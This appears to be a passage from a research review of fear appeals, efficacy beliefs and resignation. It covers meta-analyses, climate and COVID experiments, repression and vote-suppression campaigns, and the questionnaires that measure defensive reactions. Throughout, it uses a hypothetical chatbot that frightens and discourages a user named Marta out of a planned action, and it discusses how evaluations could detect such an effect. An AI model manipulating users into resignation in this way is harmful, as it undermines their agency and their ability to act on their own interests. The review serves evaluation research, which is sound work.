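Tannenbaum's team compared 92 samples whose messages included a statement about efficacy with 154 whose messages did not. The average effect was 0.43 with the statement (confidence interval 0.31 to 0.55) and 0.21 without it (0.13 to 0.29). The intervals did not overlap, which supports the weak version. The team rejected the strong version because the effect without the statement was still clearly above zero.

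This comparison is between studies that also differed in topic, audience and much else. Comparisons within a single study avoid that problem, but their results conflict. In a 2009 experiment by Wong and Cappella, stronger fear had an effect of −0.01 when the message contained little about efficacy and 0.81 when it contained a lot. Wurtele and Maddux, who tried to get women to exercise in 1987, found nearly the reverse. Stronger fear had its largest effect, 1.42, when the message did not mention efficacy, and an effect of −0.11 when the message only assured the women that they could exercise. Each of those figures comes from just 40 people, so chance may explain much of the pattern.

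In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) pooled only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behaviour, because these could directly test whether the effect of threat depends on efficacy. Researchers studying flood boards, for example, would print four leaflets, each combining a mild or frightening description of floods with strong or weak reasons to think that the boards work and are easy to fit, and then count who bought boards. Peters and his colleagues searched the studies in earlier meta-analyses, added others, and found six that qualified. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31).

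In a post on Sciencer (2016), one of the three authors says that earlier reviewers had not chosen studies rigorously enough. In the author's view, an experiment can show whether fear works only if it also raises people's confidence that they can remove the threat. The rule is sensible for testing Witte's model, but it excluded nearly all the research from sixty years.

Witte and Allen had reached a different result from a larger set of studies. They found that threat and efficacy each made messages more persuasive, with no significant interaction between them. When messages contained little efficacy information, frightening ones still persuaded people better than mild ones, which Witte's own model does not predict. However, few studies allowed this comparison, and a second test, designed around the pattern the model predicts, gave a significant result. Witte and Allen declined to choose between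 the models. The 2007 meta-analysis by de Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit found interactions between threat and response efficacy of only 0.09 to 0.14, none significant.

Bigsby and Albarracín set out to separate response efficacy from self-efficacy in a way that showed whether a message needs both, which none of the earlier teams had done. They started from the list of studies that Tannenbaum's team had used, searched for newer ones up to September 2019, and kept 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. They counted only intentions and behaviour, not attitudes. The average effect was 0.31. They then recorded whether each message encouraged people about response efficacy, discouraged them or didn't mention it, and did the same for self-efficacy.

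Fear appeals seem to work better when they tell people that the recommended action is effective (response efficacy). Appeals that did so had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those with no information on response efficacy. Telling people that they can manage the action (self-efficacy) seems to add nothing. The average effect was 0.29 for appeals that did this and 0.31 for those with no information on self-efficacy.

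The evidence on self-efficacy is limited, though. Two thirds of the messages did not mention it, and only one experiment in the collection, Wurtele and Maddux's, varied the two kinds of information separately. Bigsby and Albarracín also suggest that the self-efficacy messages may have been weak. For example, one sentence of reassurance is unlikely to stop Marta from shaking in front of a crowd.

A 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, whose results Bigsby and Albarracín summarise, supports this suspicion. It covered attempts to make people more aware of a risk, including many that were not fear appeals, and grouped them by whether people's beliefs had changed. The effect was 0.38 across eight comparisons in which only response efficacy rose, and 0.98 across seven in which self-efficacy rose as well. So self-efficacy may matter a good deal when it changes, even if sentences about it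 rarely change it.

### Why the researchers disagree

The main meta-analyses differ in what they included as much as in what they found.

| Meta-analysis | Studies included | Size | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | Stronger against weaker fear appeals, with defensive reactions among the outcomes | More than 100 articles | Stronger messages raised persuasion (r = .11 to .15) and defensiveness (r = .20) |
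| Peters and colleagues | Threat and efficacy varied independently, behaviour measured | 6 studies | Threat worked only with high efficacy (d = 0.31) |
| Sheeran and colleagues | Attempts to raise awareness of a risk, including fear appeals | 7 and 8 comparisons for the efficacy results | d = 0.98 when both efficacy beliefs rose, 0.38 when only response efficacy did |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | More against less frightening messages, with attitudes, intentions or behaviour as outcomes | 248 samples, 27,372 people | d = 0.29 overall, 0.43 with efficacy statements and 0.21 without |
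| Bigsby and Albarracín | More against less frightening messages, with intentions or behaviour as outcomes | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | d = 0.31 overall, raised only by encouraging response efficacy information |

Part of the dispute is about averages and interactions. Suppose four groups each read one of the four flood-board leaflets, then rate their intention to buy boards from 0 to 100.

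| Efficacy information | Mild leaflet | Frightening leaflet | Effect of fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Strong | 44 | 56 | +12 |

Averaged over both rows, fear raises intentions by 6 points. With a standard deviation of 20, that is a d of 0.30, almost exactly what the large meta-analyses report. Yet fear has no effect on the half of readers in the top row. If the frightened readers in that row had scored 36 instead of 40, fear would have lowered their intentions, and the average effect would still have been a rise of 4 points.

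Tannenbaum's team analyzed messages without an efficacy statement separately and found an effect of 0.21. But these messages can still reach people who are already confident that they can protect themselves. A driver who watches a film about crashes, for example, doesn't need to be told that seat belts work or how to fasten one. The 154 samples without efficacy statements probably included many people like this, so their positive average does not show how fear affects people who feel helpless. Peters and his colleagues came closer to testing this effect.

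Their strict criteria left them with only six studies, so their estimates are imprecise. Their failure to find an effect of threat under low efficacy is weak evidence that there is none, and weaker evidence of harm. Bigsby and Albarracín report that the same meta-analysis found an overall effect of fear appeals on behaviour of 0.11 across eight comparisons, which was not statistically significant. The larger meta-analyses are more precise, but they mostly address a different question and are not independent of each other. Bigsby and Albarracín reused 54 percent of the earlier team's sample and added only 15 comparisons, so it is unsurprising that the two estimates, 0.29 and 0.31, are close.

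The argument sharpened in 2018, when Kok, Peters and colleagues concluded in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* that the evidence "does not support positive effects of fear appeals" and accused fellow health psychologists of promoting the method anyway. According to Moussaoui and colleagues, the paper drew seven published replies, including one from White and Albarracín. Institutions also disagreed. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favoured fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thought they did not work.

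Much of the exchange concerned pictures on cigarette packets, such as photographs of diseased lungs. Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018) answered in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting* that newer studies, from 2016 and 2017, showed the pictures reducing smoking. Malouff (2018) agreed with Kok's team in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour* that behaviour is the most important thing to change, but disagreed about how researchers can show causation and how much self-efficacy smokers have. Smokers' self-efficacy matters for the theory because, if most of them already believe they could quit, frightening pictures should work on them even if Kok's team is right about efficacy.

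The two sides ended up closer than their papers' titles suggest. They agreed that frightening messages do little for people with low efficacy beliefs unless something else raises those beliefs. They still disagreed about whether such people show no response or move away from the recommended action.

### What "no backfire" shows

Tannenbaum's team concluded that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. They defined a backfire as a negative d, meaning that the more frightened group ends up further from the recommendation than the comparison group. Individual experiments produced negative values, but no category of experiments had an average clearly below zero. The category that came closest had an average of −0.11, with an interval of −0.41 to 0.18. It contained 18 samples in which the message mentioned death and asked people to give up something that made them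 feel good about themselves, such as a tan.

This result is sound for public health messages and should reassure someone who writes leaflets about flood boards, but it applies much less well to messages meant to make people give up. The team scored every outcome in the direction that the message recommended. If they had included Marta's chatbot, her staying at home would have counted as a success and raised the average. A message meant to frighten people into abandoning a plan backfires only if they carry on with it. The absence of backfires therefore doesn't show that fear cannot discourage people when that is the aim.

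Hardly any of the messages had that aim. Some did contain discouraging efficacy information, usually so that researchers could compare it with encouraging information. Bigsby and Albarracín were the first to count these messages separately from those that left efficacy out. The average d in the table compares people who got the frightening message with people who got a milder one or none. The coefficient b estimates how much the discouraging information changed that effect.

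| Discouraging information about | Comparisons | People | Average d (95% interval) | Coefficient b (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response efficacy | 17 | 1,311 | 0.23 (0.19 to 0.28) | 0.14 (−0.22 to 0.51) |
| Self-efficacy | 10 | 575 | 0.09 (−0.05 to 0.23) | −0.10 (−0.83 to 0.63) |
| Both together | 8 | 543 | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.27) | −0.24 (−0.62 to 0.13) |

The first two rows each include the eight comparisons in the third. If those eight are counted only once, 19 of the 158 comparisons included any discouraging information, covering about 1,340 of the 19,736 people. The interval in the second row is so wide because only two comparisons, with 32 people in total, discouraged readers about self-efficacy alone.

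Marta's chatbot discouraged her in both ways, so the eight comparisons that combined the two kinds are the closest match to it in these meta-analyses. Their b of −0.24 is the effect of the combination beyond the separate effects of the two kinds. The three coefficients add up to −0.20, the estimated difference between a fear appeal that discourages readers in both ways and one that leaves out efficacy.

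The interval around −0.24 is compatible with anything from a large loss of persuasion to a slight gain. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, it runs from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 3. Given the interval's width, the analysis would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 11 points, or roughly half a standard deviation. It could easily have missed an 8-point drop in intentions, which would matter a great deal if a model caused it in thousands of campaigners.

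The average d of 0.17 in the same row seems to suggest the opposite, since people who got frightening and discouraging messages still moved towards the recommendation. But in an experiment that varies fear and efficacy separately, the less frightened group may have read the same discouraging sentences. If both groups were equally discouraged, comparing them would measure only the effect of the extra fear. Bigsby and Albarracín offer two other explanations. Researchers may have written their frightening messages more persuasively than their mild ones, or any mention of efficacy, even a negative one, may have led people to think about what they could do.

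The discouraging sentences were also fairly mild. One message about HIV included the sentence "Even while using a condom, it is possible to become infected with HIV". Another, which urged people to seek help, included a warning that talking to a stranger about their problem would probably be difficult. A reader could dismiss these remarks, or accept both and still follow the advice. Nobody tailored them to a particular reader's doubts or repeated them when the reader objected.

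A further analysis by Bigsby and Albarracín used 19 comparisons, with 2,166 people, from experiments that had varied efficacy information as well as fear. It looked only at people who had read the frightening versions. Those who also got encouraging efficacy information scored 0.79 standard deviations higher on intentions and behaviour than those who got discouraging information or none, a difference more than twice the average effect of fear itself. The analysis can't show how much of this difference came from encouragement raising intentions and how much from discouragement lowering them, because it grouped discouraging messages with those that gave no efficacy information and had no measure of what people intended beforehand. If it all came from discouragement, a frightening message that lowered people's confidence would be a powerful way to stop them from acting, but if it all came from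 encouragement, discouragement might do nothing.

Bigsby and Albarracín think that researchers avoid discouraging messages partly because it seems unethical to make people feel less able to protect themselves. That caution is reasonable, but it means researchers have been least willing to run the experiments most likely to show fear making people give up, so the gap in the evidence isn't random. Both of the large meta-analyses tested for publication bias and found little sign of it, but those tests look for missing results from experiments that took place and can't detect experiments that nobody ran.

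Allen and Witte warned campaigners that frightening messages without workable advice might backfire among people with low self-efficacy. Their meta-analysis found the most defensiveness when messages combined strong fear appeals with weak efficacy information. This makes it plausible that fear could be used deliberately to discourage people from acting, but the pooled experiments don't show whether that works.

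## Studies in which frightening messages reduced action

In a few experiments, frightened people did less, which an average across many experiments can hide. Such results have appeared in studies of climate change, COVID-19 and political protest. Some of these studies also recorded what people believed, which helps to separate resignation from other reasons for doing less, such as tiredness or a realistic fear of arrest.

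### A climate message that people shared but did less work for

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 of the 36 methods that behavioural scientists had proposed for encouraging climate action. The study included 59,440 people in 63 countries, with a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One of the 11 methods was a "doom and gloom" text with photographs, which said that climate change was happening faster than scientists had thought and that anyone who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

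Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, such as carbon taxes, on scales from 0 to 100. They also said whether they would share a fact about diet and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they did a dull task: searching a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page a participant finished. Participants could do up to eight pages and stop whenever they liked.

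| Outcome | Average effect of the doom text | Best result among the 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No clear effect | +2.3 points (1.6 to 2.9), from making climate change feel closer to home |
| Support for climate policy | No clear effect | +2.6 points (2.0 to 3.2), from writing a letter to a future generation |
| Willingness to share the fact | +12.1% (9.8 to 14.6) | The doom text itself |
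| Pages of the tree-planting task | Fell, by less than one page out of eight | None did better than the control |

The ranges in brackets are 94 percent credible regions, which have a 94 percent chance of containing the true effect. The fall in tree planting was small. About half of all participants completed all eight pages, so the task could show a loss of effort more easily than a gain.

The doom text reduced support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate, a loss that doesn't show in the overall average. Many of them already doubted the threat, so reactance or denial explains their response better than resignation does. Convinced people did less work to plant trees after reading the text too, even though it barely changed how sure they were of climate change and made them keener to post about it.

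Marta responded similarly to her chatbot. Her belief in the flood stayed the same, but her effort fell. If Vlasceanu's team had measured only beliefs and willingness to share, the doom text would have looked harmless or even useful.

### Hopelessness or tired participants

Members of the team discussed the result in Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here’s How to Stimulate Climate Action*, writing that doom and gloom can "induce helplessness" and that individual action may seem futile when the stakes are so large. They were more cautious in their paper, which lists futility as one of several possible explanations. The data fit at least one of the others rather well.

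Differences in length may partly explain why some interventions reduced tree planting, since those interventions also took the longest. People in the control group had to spend only 10 seconds on their Dickens passage, while some of the other exercises took several minutes. Someone who has set aside a quarter of an hour for a survey has less patience for searching through numbers after a long exercise. When the team adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, but five of the other interventions appeared to increase planting.

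Several messages that offered no reason for despair also reduced tree planting. The letter to a future generation reduced it but raised policy support more than anything else did. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, which compares three messages about social norms, reports that an invitation to work together on climate change, followed by 15 questions, reduced planting. Even a hopeful account of successful collective action, such as the recovery of the ozone layer, seems to have reduced planting somewhat.

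*Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries* analyses the answers of 5,167 people in the doom group, who rated eight emotions before and after reading. Fear, anger, anxiety, depression and guilt all rose. People who felt more of these emotions did more on every outcome, including the online task. Indifference, rather than helplessness, was the main predictor of doing less.

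If despair had caused the fall in planting, the readers who felt most helpless would probably have planted the fewest trees. The analysis is still only moderate evidence against despair as the cause, because it compares people who all read the same text. Someone who cares deeply about the climate is likely to be both more upset by the text and more willing to search for numbers, regardless of how the text affected their behavior.

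The experiment also didn't ask participants whether they thought planting eight trees was worthwhile, which could have settled the matter. Just before the task, the instructions told everyone that planting trees is one of the best ways to combat climate change, but a participant could have accepted this and still thought that eight trees were too few to bother with. The closest item in the belief questionnaire was whether action is necessary to avoid a global catastrophe, and a fatalist could agree with that while thinking action will come too late.

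The way the team selected its data may have hidden some of the effect. The analysis covered only people who completed a practice page of the number task after reading their assigned text, so it left out anyone discouraged enough to quit at that page. If the doom text made more people quit there than the Dickens passage did, the true loss of effort was larger than the reported one.

On balance, the fall in planting looks real, and tiredness probably explains a good part of it. It is unclear whether hopelessness explains the rest. Expert judgement is unlikely to settle this, because in a linked forecasting study neither academics nor the public could accurately predict how the interventions would change tree planting, when compared with simple rules such as assuming no effect. Asking specialists to read a chatbot's discouraging messages may therefore be an unreliable way to assess them.

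### Climate advocacy

People can plant a tree alone, but Marta wanted to join others in putting pressure on a council. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) criticised the earlier experiment for focusing on individual behaviour. They tested 17 interventions on 31,324 US residents and measured three kinds of advocacy: raising public awareness (for instance by joining a climate group or committing to attend a demonstration), political advocacy and financial advocacy.

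The most consistently effective intervention increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. It combined descriptions of successful campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's part in winning climate legislation, with a promise that taking part would make people happier and connect them with others. The descriptions concern collective efficacy, the belief that people acting together can succeed, which is the belief Marta's chatbot attacked.

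Another of the most effective interventions stressed loss, describing warming as a stain on America's national parks and urging people to fight "before it is too late". It worked even among Republicans. An alarming message can therefore increase collective action, at least when it presents the fight as worthwhile.

These results suggest that raising collective efficacy makes people more willing to campaign, but they are weaker evidence of what happens when someone lowers it. The most effective intervention also combined efficacy with a promise of happiness, and either part may have caused most of the effect. Many of the people it influenced had probably not planned to campaign, whereas Marta had. Talking someone out of an existing plan may be easier or harder than talking a bystander into a new one.

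"Negative emotion" covers feelings that may have opposite effects. *Fear motivates and dread stalls* (Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 418 people in the UK in which those who felt more fear supported climate policy more, while those who felt more dread supported it less. Helplessness did not predict support, and none of the ten emotions measured predicted climate action. The survey can't show causation, but its results suggest that a question about how frightened someone feels should distinguish fear from dread.

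### Making COVID-19 seem unstoppable

Researchers rarely try to make people fatalistic, but two teams came close during the pandemic. *Fatalism, beliefs, and behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and the UK. One group saw the upper end of experts' estimates of how infectious the virus was, another saw the lower end, and a control group saw neither. The more infectious people believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to keep their distance from others. The researchers called this the "fatalism effect".

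The messages contained no claim that distancing was useless. To be affected, people only had to change their estimate of the danger, as in Kerwin's account of fatalism, where a high enough risk makes caution seem pointless. But most participants had greatly overestimated the danger, and the experts' figures brought their estimates down. Like Kerwin's experiment in Malawi, this one is better evidence that reassuring facts can reduce fatalism than that frightening facts can create it.

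The effect of raising a person's perceived risk may also depend on how high it already was. In an earlier analysis of the Malawi data, Kerwin estimated that a 1 percent rise in the perceived risk of HIV reduced sexual risk-taking by 2.3 percent among people with the lowest initial beliefs about the risk, but increased it by 2.9 percent among those with the highest. A persuader who exaggerated a danger to both groups would make the first more careful and the second less careful.

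Hayes and Clerk (2021), in *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, tried to make people more fatalistic with an argument. On 27 March 2020, they assigned 851 Americans to read a fatalistic opinion piece, an optimistic one or nothing. Both pieces opened with the same frightening paragraph, which called the virus an invisible killer and said that more than 25,000 people had already died. The fatalistic author then argued that the virus was unstoppable, that nobody would keep their distance for two years, and that it would be better to let the disease run its course. The optimistic author pointed to China and South Korea as proof that distancing worked.

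Participants then rated 16 statements about fatalism, such as "There is no effective way to stop covid-19 from spreading", and 11 about their support for distancing and lockdowns. The table shows how much each piece changed their ratings compared with reading nothing.

| Piece | Fatalism (d) | Support for distancing and lockdowns (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Fatalistic | +0.17 | 0.00 |
| Optimistic | −0.22 | +0.21 |

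The fatalistic piece made people slightly more fatalistic, but its estimated effect on what they intended to do was zero. With about 280 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.17 to 0.17, so a small effect in either direction is possible. This is only tentative evidence that people can feel somewhat more hopeless and still carry on.

A small fall in support could easily fit inside that interval. Fatalism and support were very strongly correlated (−0.78). If all of that correlation reflected fatalism reducing support, a rise of 0.17 in fatalism should have lowered support by about 0.13. The study was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. The correlation also exaggerates the link, because the two questionnaires overlap. One "fatalism" item is the claim that social distancing is not a good way to fight the virus, and anyone who agrees with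 it will naturally score low on support for distancing.

The zero could also be the result of two effects cancelling out. The fatalistic group read a frightening paragraph and then an argument for giving up, while the comparison group read nothing. The frightening paragraph might have increased support for distancing and the argument reduced it by the same amount. Comparing the two opinion pieces with each other removes this problem, since both contained the same threat. People who read the fatalistic piece scored about a fifth of a standard deviation lower on support for distancing than people who read the optimistic one. Part of that gap may come from the argument in the fatalistic piece that distancing was costly, which is a reason to stop even for someone who believes it works.

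Fatalistic participants also reported more depression but less fear and insecurity. Hayes and Clerk had expected them to be less anxious, on the theory that giving up removes the strain of trying to control something uncontrollable. This would complicate any test that used felt fear as a warning sign, because a person who has given up could look calmer than one who is still trying. However, *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal* reports that fear of COVID-19 was associated with more fatalism in Switzerland and was unrelated to it in Israel.

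### An experiment in which neither fear nor discouragement did anything

Richmond, Sharpe and Menzies (2022), in *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, varied threat and efficacy separately, as Witte's model requires. In July 2020 they gave each of 375 Australian women one of four mock news articles. Each article reported on the virus in a threatening or reassuring tone, and presented precautions such as hand-washing as either effective and easy or possibly unnecessary and hard to keep up. The women then rated their intentions to take ten precautions, for a total score of up to 70.

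| Efficacy information | Reassuring tone | Threatening tone |
|---|---|---|
| Discouraging | 58.0 | 58.2 |
| Encouraging | 58.2 | 57.8 |

Witte's model predicts the most rejection when an article is both frightening and discouraging, but intentions in that condition were as high as in any other. In a further analysis, the data were at least 7.5 times more likely if the articles had no effect than under any of the alternatives the researchers considered.

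The articles barely changed the beliefs they were meant to change, so the study tested weak messages. The threatening tone raised the sense of threat from 16.5 to 16.9 on a scale from 3 to 21. The discouraging version did not change response efficacy and lowered self-efficacy only to 5.8 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for the encouraging version, so few of these women can have felt helpless. They were also already following most of the official advice, and Australia had only recently eased a national lockdown.

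An earlier pilot study with 90 people used a threatening article that raised the sense of threat much more (d = 0.84). Intentions rose slightly (d = 0.32), but with a sample that small, the rise could be due to chance. Richmond's team also describes a 2020 experiment by Heffner and colleagues, in which a threatening COVID-19 message worked no better or worse than one meant to build efficacy and concern for others, but made people feel worse.

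Reading a single article amid months of news is a poor model of a long conversation with a chatbot. The Australian study is still a useful standard for testing such conversations, because Richmond's team checked whether each belief had changed. Without that check, the identical intentions could have been mistaken for evidence that discouraged people keep acting anyway.

### When acting is the frightening option

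Most fear appeals present action as a safe way to avoid a danger, but governments that want to prevent protest make people afraid of protesting. The political scientist Lauren Young (2019), in *The Psychology of State Repression*, studied this tactic among 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe, where the state has used violence against its opponents. She randomly assigned some of them to an exercise that made them mildly afraid and the others to a neutral one.

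Fear substantially reduced both participants' willingness to dissent in hypothetical situations and the dissent Young measured in their behaviour. It also made them more pessimistic about things that affect whether dissent is worthwhile, and less willing to take risks.

The change in pessimism is the most relevant result for AI systems, because the exercise did not argue that dissent was hopeless. People who became afraid drew gloomier conclusions from what they already knew. A chatbot that keeps someone frightened might therefore weaken their belief that an action would work, without telling them it would fail.

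Even so, Young's participants had good reason to fear what might happen if they dissented. A person who stays home because the police may beat them has not necessarily become a fatalist, and might go out the next day if the streets were safe. Marta faced embarrassment at worst. The result may not apply to someone like her, who mainly fears the flood and for whom speaking is one way to reduce the danger.

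Haifeng Huang, who studies Chinese politics, examined a different way of discouraging dissent in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018). "Hard" propaganda is so crude that few people find it convincing. Huang argues that governments use it anyway to display power, since a state that can widely broadcast slogans nobody believes can presumably also deal with protesters.

His survey experiments in China supported this account. Hard propaganda worsened people's opinion of the government, so it failed by the usual measure of persuasion. But it also made them less willing to protest, at least in the short run, which matters more to a government worried about unrest.

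Respondents who saw the propaganda criticised the government more, which they presumably would not have done if it had only made them more careful about what they told the survey. Willingness to protest is only a stated intention, however. Huang's result also does not show whether people feared punishment or simply concluded that protest would fail against such a strong state (low response efficacy), because either would produce the same answer to a question about protesting.

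An AI evaluation needs separate questions about a person's attitude and their intention to act, or it could make the mistake that Huang avoided. Suppose a chatbot tells Marta that the council is corrupt and always wins. She might become angrier with the council but less likely to attend the meeting and speak. An evaluation that asked only about her attitude could wrongly conclude that she had become a more committed campaigner.

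### Campaigns meant to keep people from voting

Before the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, used fake social media accounts to pose as American activists. The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in a 2019 report that the company had targeted Black Americans more than any other group. Much of the material aimed at them was about racism and police violence. Those posts could frighten or anger people, but they mostly served to attract followers, and many did not mention the election.

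The Internet Research Agency's posts that discouraged voting relied more on distrust and futility than on fear. *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency* (DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues, 2018) describes posts telling people to stay at home because their votes would not matter, and others promoting a third-party candidate. Some gave false instructions, such as that people could vote by text message. Later American campaigns unconnected to the agency used other approaches, including making people afraid to vote.

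| Content | Example | Why someone might not vote |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | In 2016 a fake Instagram account called "Woke Blacks" argued that not voting was better than choosing the lesser of two evils | Neither winner seems worth having |
| Fear of voting | In 2020 recorded calls told Detroit residents that voting by post would expose their details to police and debt collectors | Voting seems dangerous |
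| Futility | In 2024 an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters that their votes mattered in November, not in that week's primary | This particular vote seems useless |
| False instructions | In 2016 posts claimed that people could vote by text message | They believe they have already voted |

Only some of these could produce resignation. Someone who follows the false instructions hasn't given up on anything, and someone who is afraid of debt collectors may still think voting works. The posts about futility and the more despairing kinds of distrust come closest. They needed no frightening content, so a check for fear appeals would have missed them.

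It is much harder to establish whether the Russian posts kept people at home. Black turnout fell from 66.6 percent in 2012 to 59.6 percent in 2016, according to the Pew Research Center's analysis of census data. But Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot, and several states had introduced stricter voting rules since 2012. We can't separate the effects of these changes from any effect of the Russian posts using a national turnout figure, which also doesn't tell us who saw them.

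Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) came closer to a test in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, which linked survey answers to the posts that had appeared in respondents' Twitter feeds. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposure to the campaign, and strong Republicans were exposed the most. The team found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting behaviour.

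That is good evidence against large effects on the average Twitter user. It is weaker evidence about Black voters, because the people who saw most of the Russian posts on Twitter were mainly Republicans, and much of the material aimed at Black Americans was on Facebook and Instagram. Exposure was also not random. People who followed an account that called both candidates frauds may already have been losing interest in voting, which would make the posts look more effective than they were.

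Research on ordinary negative campaigning gives some reason to doubt that discouraging beliefs directly reduce turnout. In *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (2007), a meta-analysis, Lau, Sigelman and Rovner found no reliable evidence that attack adverts reduce turnout, although the adverts slightly lowered people's trust in government and their sense that they could influence politics. However, those adverts usually aim to win votes for someone, and everyone sees much the same version.

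A better study could easily measure turnout, because American states keep records of who voted in each election and researchers would not have to rely on people's memories or honesty. But they would have to choose some voters at random and try to talk them out of voting, and few ethics boards would allow that in a real election.

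## Questionnaires and behavioural tasks that detect resignation

Turnout records show who didn't vote, but not why. To detect resignation, a researcher has to measure whether people still believe in the danger, whether they think they can do anything about it, and whether they have dropped a plan to act. The researcher also has to rule out denial, avoidance and reactance, which can also keep people from voting. Psychologists have questionnaires for most of these states, but they designed few of them to measure the effects of a single conversation.

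A questionnaire usually has several statements on the same subject, and researchers check whether people answer them consistently. They commonly use Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1, and many want at least .70. A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures what its name suggests. Ten statements about finding a chatbot rude could have an alpha of .95 without measuring resignation. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. A high correlation is reassuring for a lasting trait, but a questionnaire about lasting traits may barely detect how a chatbot affected someone in the past twenty minutes.

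### Threat and efficacy scores

Witte's Risk Behavior Diagnosis Scale covers the beliefs that matter most here by asking people how far they agree with statements about severity, susceptibility, response efficacy and self-efficacy. *Examples of items from Dr. Kim Witte* (Witte, 2010) applies it to skin cancer. People rate statements from 1 to 7, including that skin cancer is a serious threat to their health, that they will probably develop it, that sunscreen prevents it and that reapplying sunscreen after a swim is easy. Researchers substitute their own danger and action, and Witte tells them to be specific about both. For Marta, that would mean naming a flood in her street and a speech on Thursday. A vaguer item could miss resignation, because someone who has given up on the speech might still agree that "getting involved" works.

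Witte's formula subtracts threat from efficacy:

**discriminating value = efficacy − threat**

A positive value predicts danger control and a negative one predicts fear control. In Witte's example, someone's four answers about the threat of AIDS, each from 1 to 7, add up to 22. If their four answers about condoms add up to 7, the value is −15, and they are expected to avoid or reject the message. If those answers add up to 23, the value is +1, and they are expected to take precautions.

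In her own studies, Witte first standardised both scores by expressing each as a number of standard deviations above or below the group's average. This gives threat and efficacy a common unit, but a positive value then shows only that a person stands higher in the group on efficacy than on threat. Roughly half the group could still come out positive even if everyone in it despaired.

Zero is no better as a dividing line when the values are not standardised. Gould, Watt and colleagues (2014), in *Using the risk behaviour diagnosis scale to understand Australian Aboriginal smoking*, calculated raw values for 121 Aboriginal smokers in New South Wales. The 102 smokers with values of zero or below should have been controlling their fear, but 63 of them had a strong intention to quit. The paper describes low values as going with stronger intentions, although its totals imply that strong intentions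 were more common among smokers with positive values (17 of 19). So the formula ranked people roughly as Witte's theory predicts but put the boundary in the wrong place. The values were unrelated to defensive reactions.

Subtraction also discards information, a criticism that Gould and colleagues credit to Popova. Someone who scores 7 for both threat and efficacy gets a value of 0, and so does someone who scores 1 for both and has barely thought about the danger. A falling value can also have different causes. Marta's would fall if she lost confidence in her speech, but also if she became more worried about the flood and rehearsed harder. A researcher looking for resignation should keep the two scores separate and check which one changed.

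It also helps to measure the two kinds of efficacy separately and to ask about ability rather than ease. In the Australian study, the alpha for self-efficacy rose from .71 to .82 when the team dropped a statement that stopping smoking is easy. People can find something hard and still think they can do it, as Marta did when she decided to speak in public.

Ratings like these can move within one session. A single article moved them in the pilot for Richmond's COVID-19 experiment. But people who start near the top of a scale have little room to move up. Witte found that nearly everyone called AIDS extremely serious whatever message they had read, so she asked participants to rank it among seven ways to die, including drowning and torture. That spread the answers out, but the alpha for her whole threat score was only .66 in one study and .57 in another. In the climate experiment by Vlasceanu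 and colleagues, belief in climate change averaged 85.7 out of 100. With scores that close to the top, a scale can still show belief holding steady or falling, but it could easily fail to detect a persuader who makes a danger seem so large that resisting it looks pointless.

### Denial, avoidance and reactance

Researchers mostly measure defensive reactions by asking people about the message they have just read. The statements below are paraphrases, and stronger agreement with any of them counts as a more defensive reaction.

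| Reaction | Example statement | Reliability | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the threat away | Doctors will find a cure for this | .83 | 230 adults in Mexico and Chile, by Moussaoui and colleagues |
| Message derogation | The message was overblown | .78 | 146 students, by Witte |
| Defensive avoidance | My first instinct was not to think about it | .61 | The same 146 students |
| Avoidance, measured as "suppression" | My first reaction was not to want to think about it | .79 | The same 230 adults |
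| Reactance | The message tried to manipulate me | .66 to .76 | Witte's 146 students and an earlier group of 40 |

Because these statements refer to a particular message, they can measure a reaction to it immediately. Participants can't answer them beforehand, though, so researchers have no baseline score and need a comparison group that has read or discussed something neutral.

Message derogation, such as calling a message exaggerated, is a poor measure of denial because a resident could find a leaflet exaggerated and still expect a flood. Witte nevertheless treats this response as a way of denying the message's importance, and Moussaoui's team used a very similar statement in their denial scale. A fall in the person's own threat rating, as in Joan's case, is better evidence of denial.

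Avoidance is harder to ask about. Witte thought her scale was unreliable because people who are avoiding a subject don't know they are doing it, so she checked the answers against a memory test and lists of what people had been thinking. Moussaoui's team considered avoidance too difficult to measure in an online survey and asked only whether people wanted to think about the diseases.

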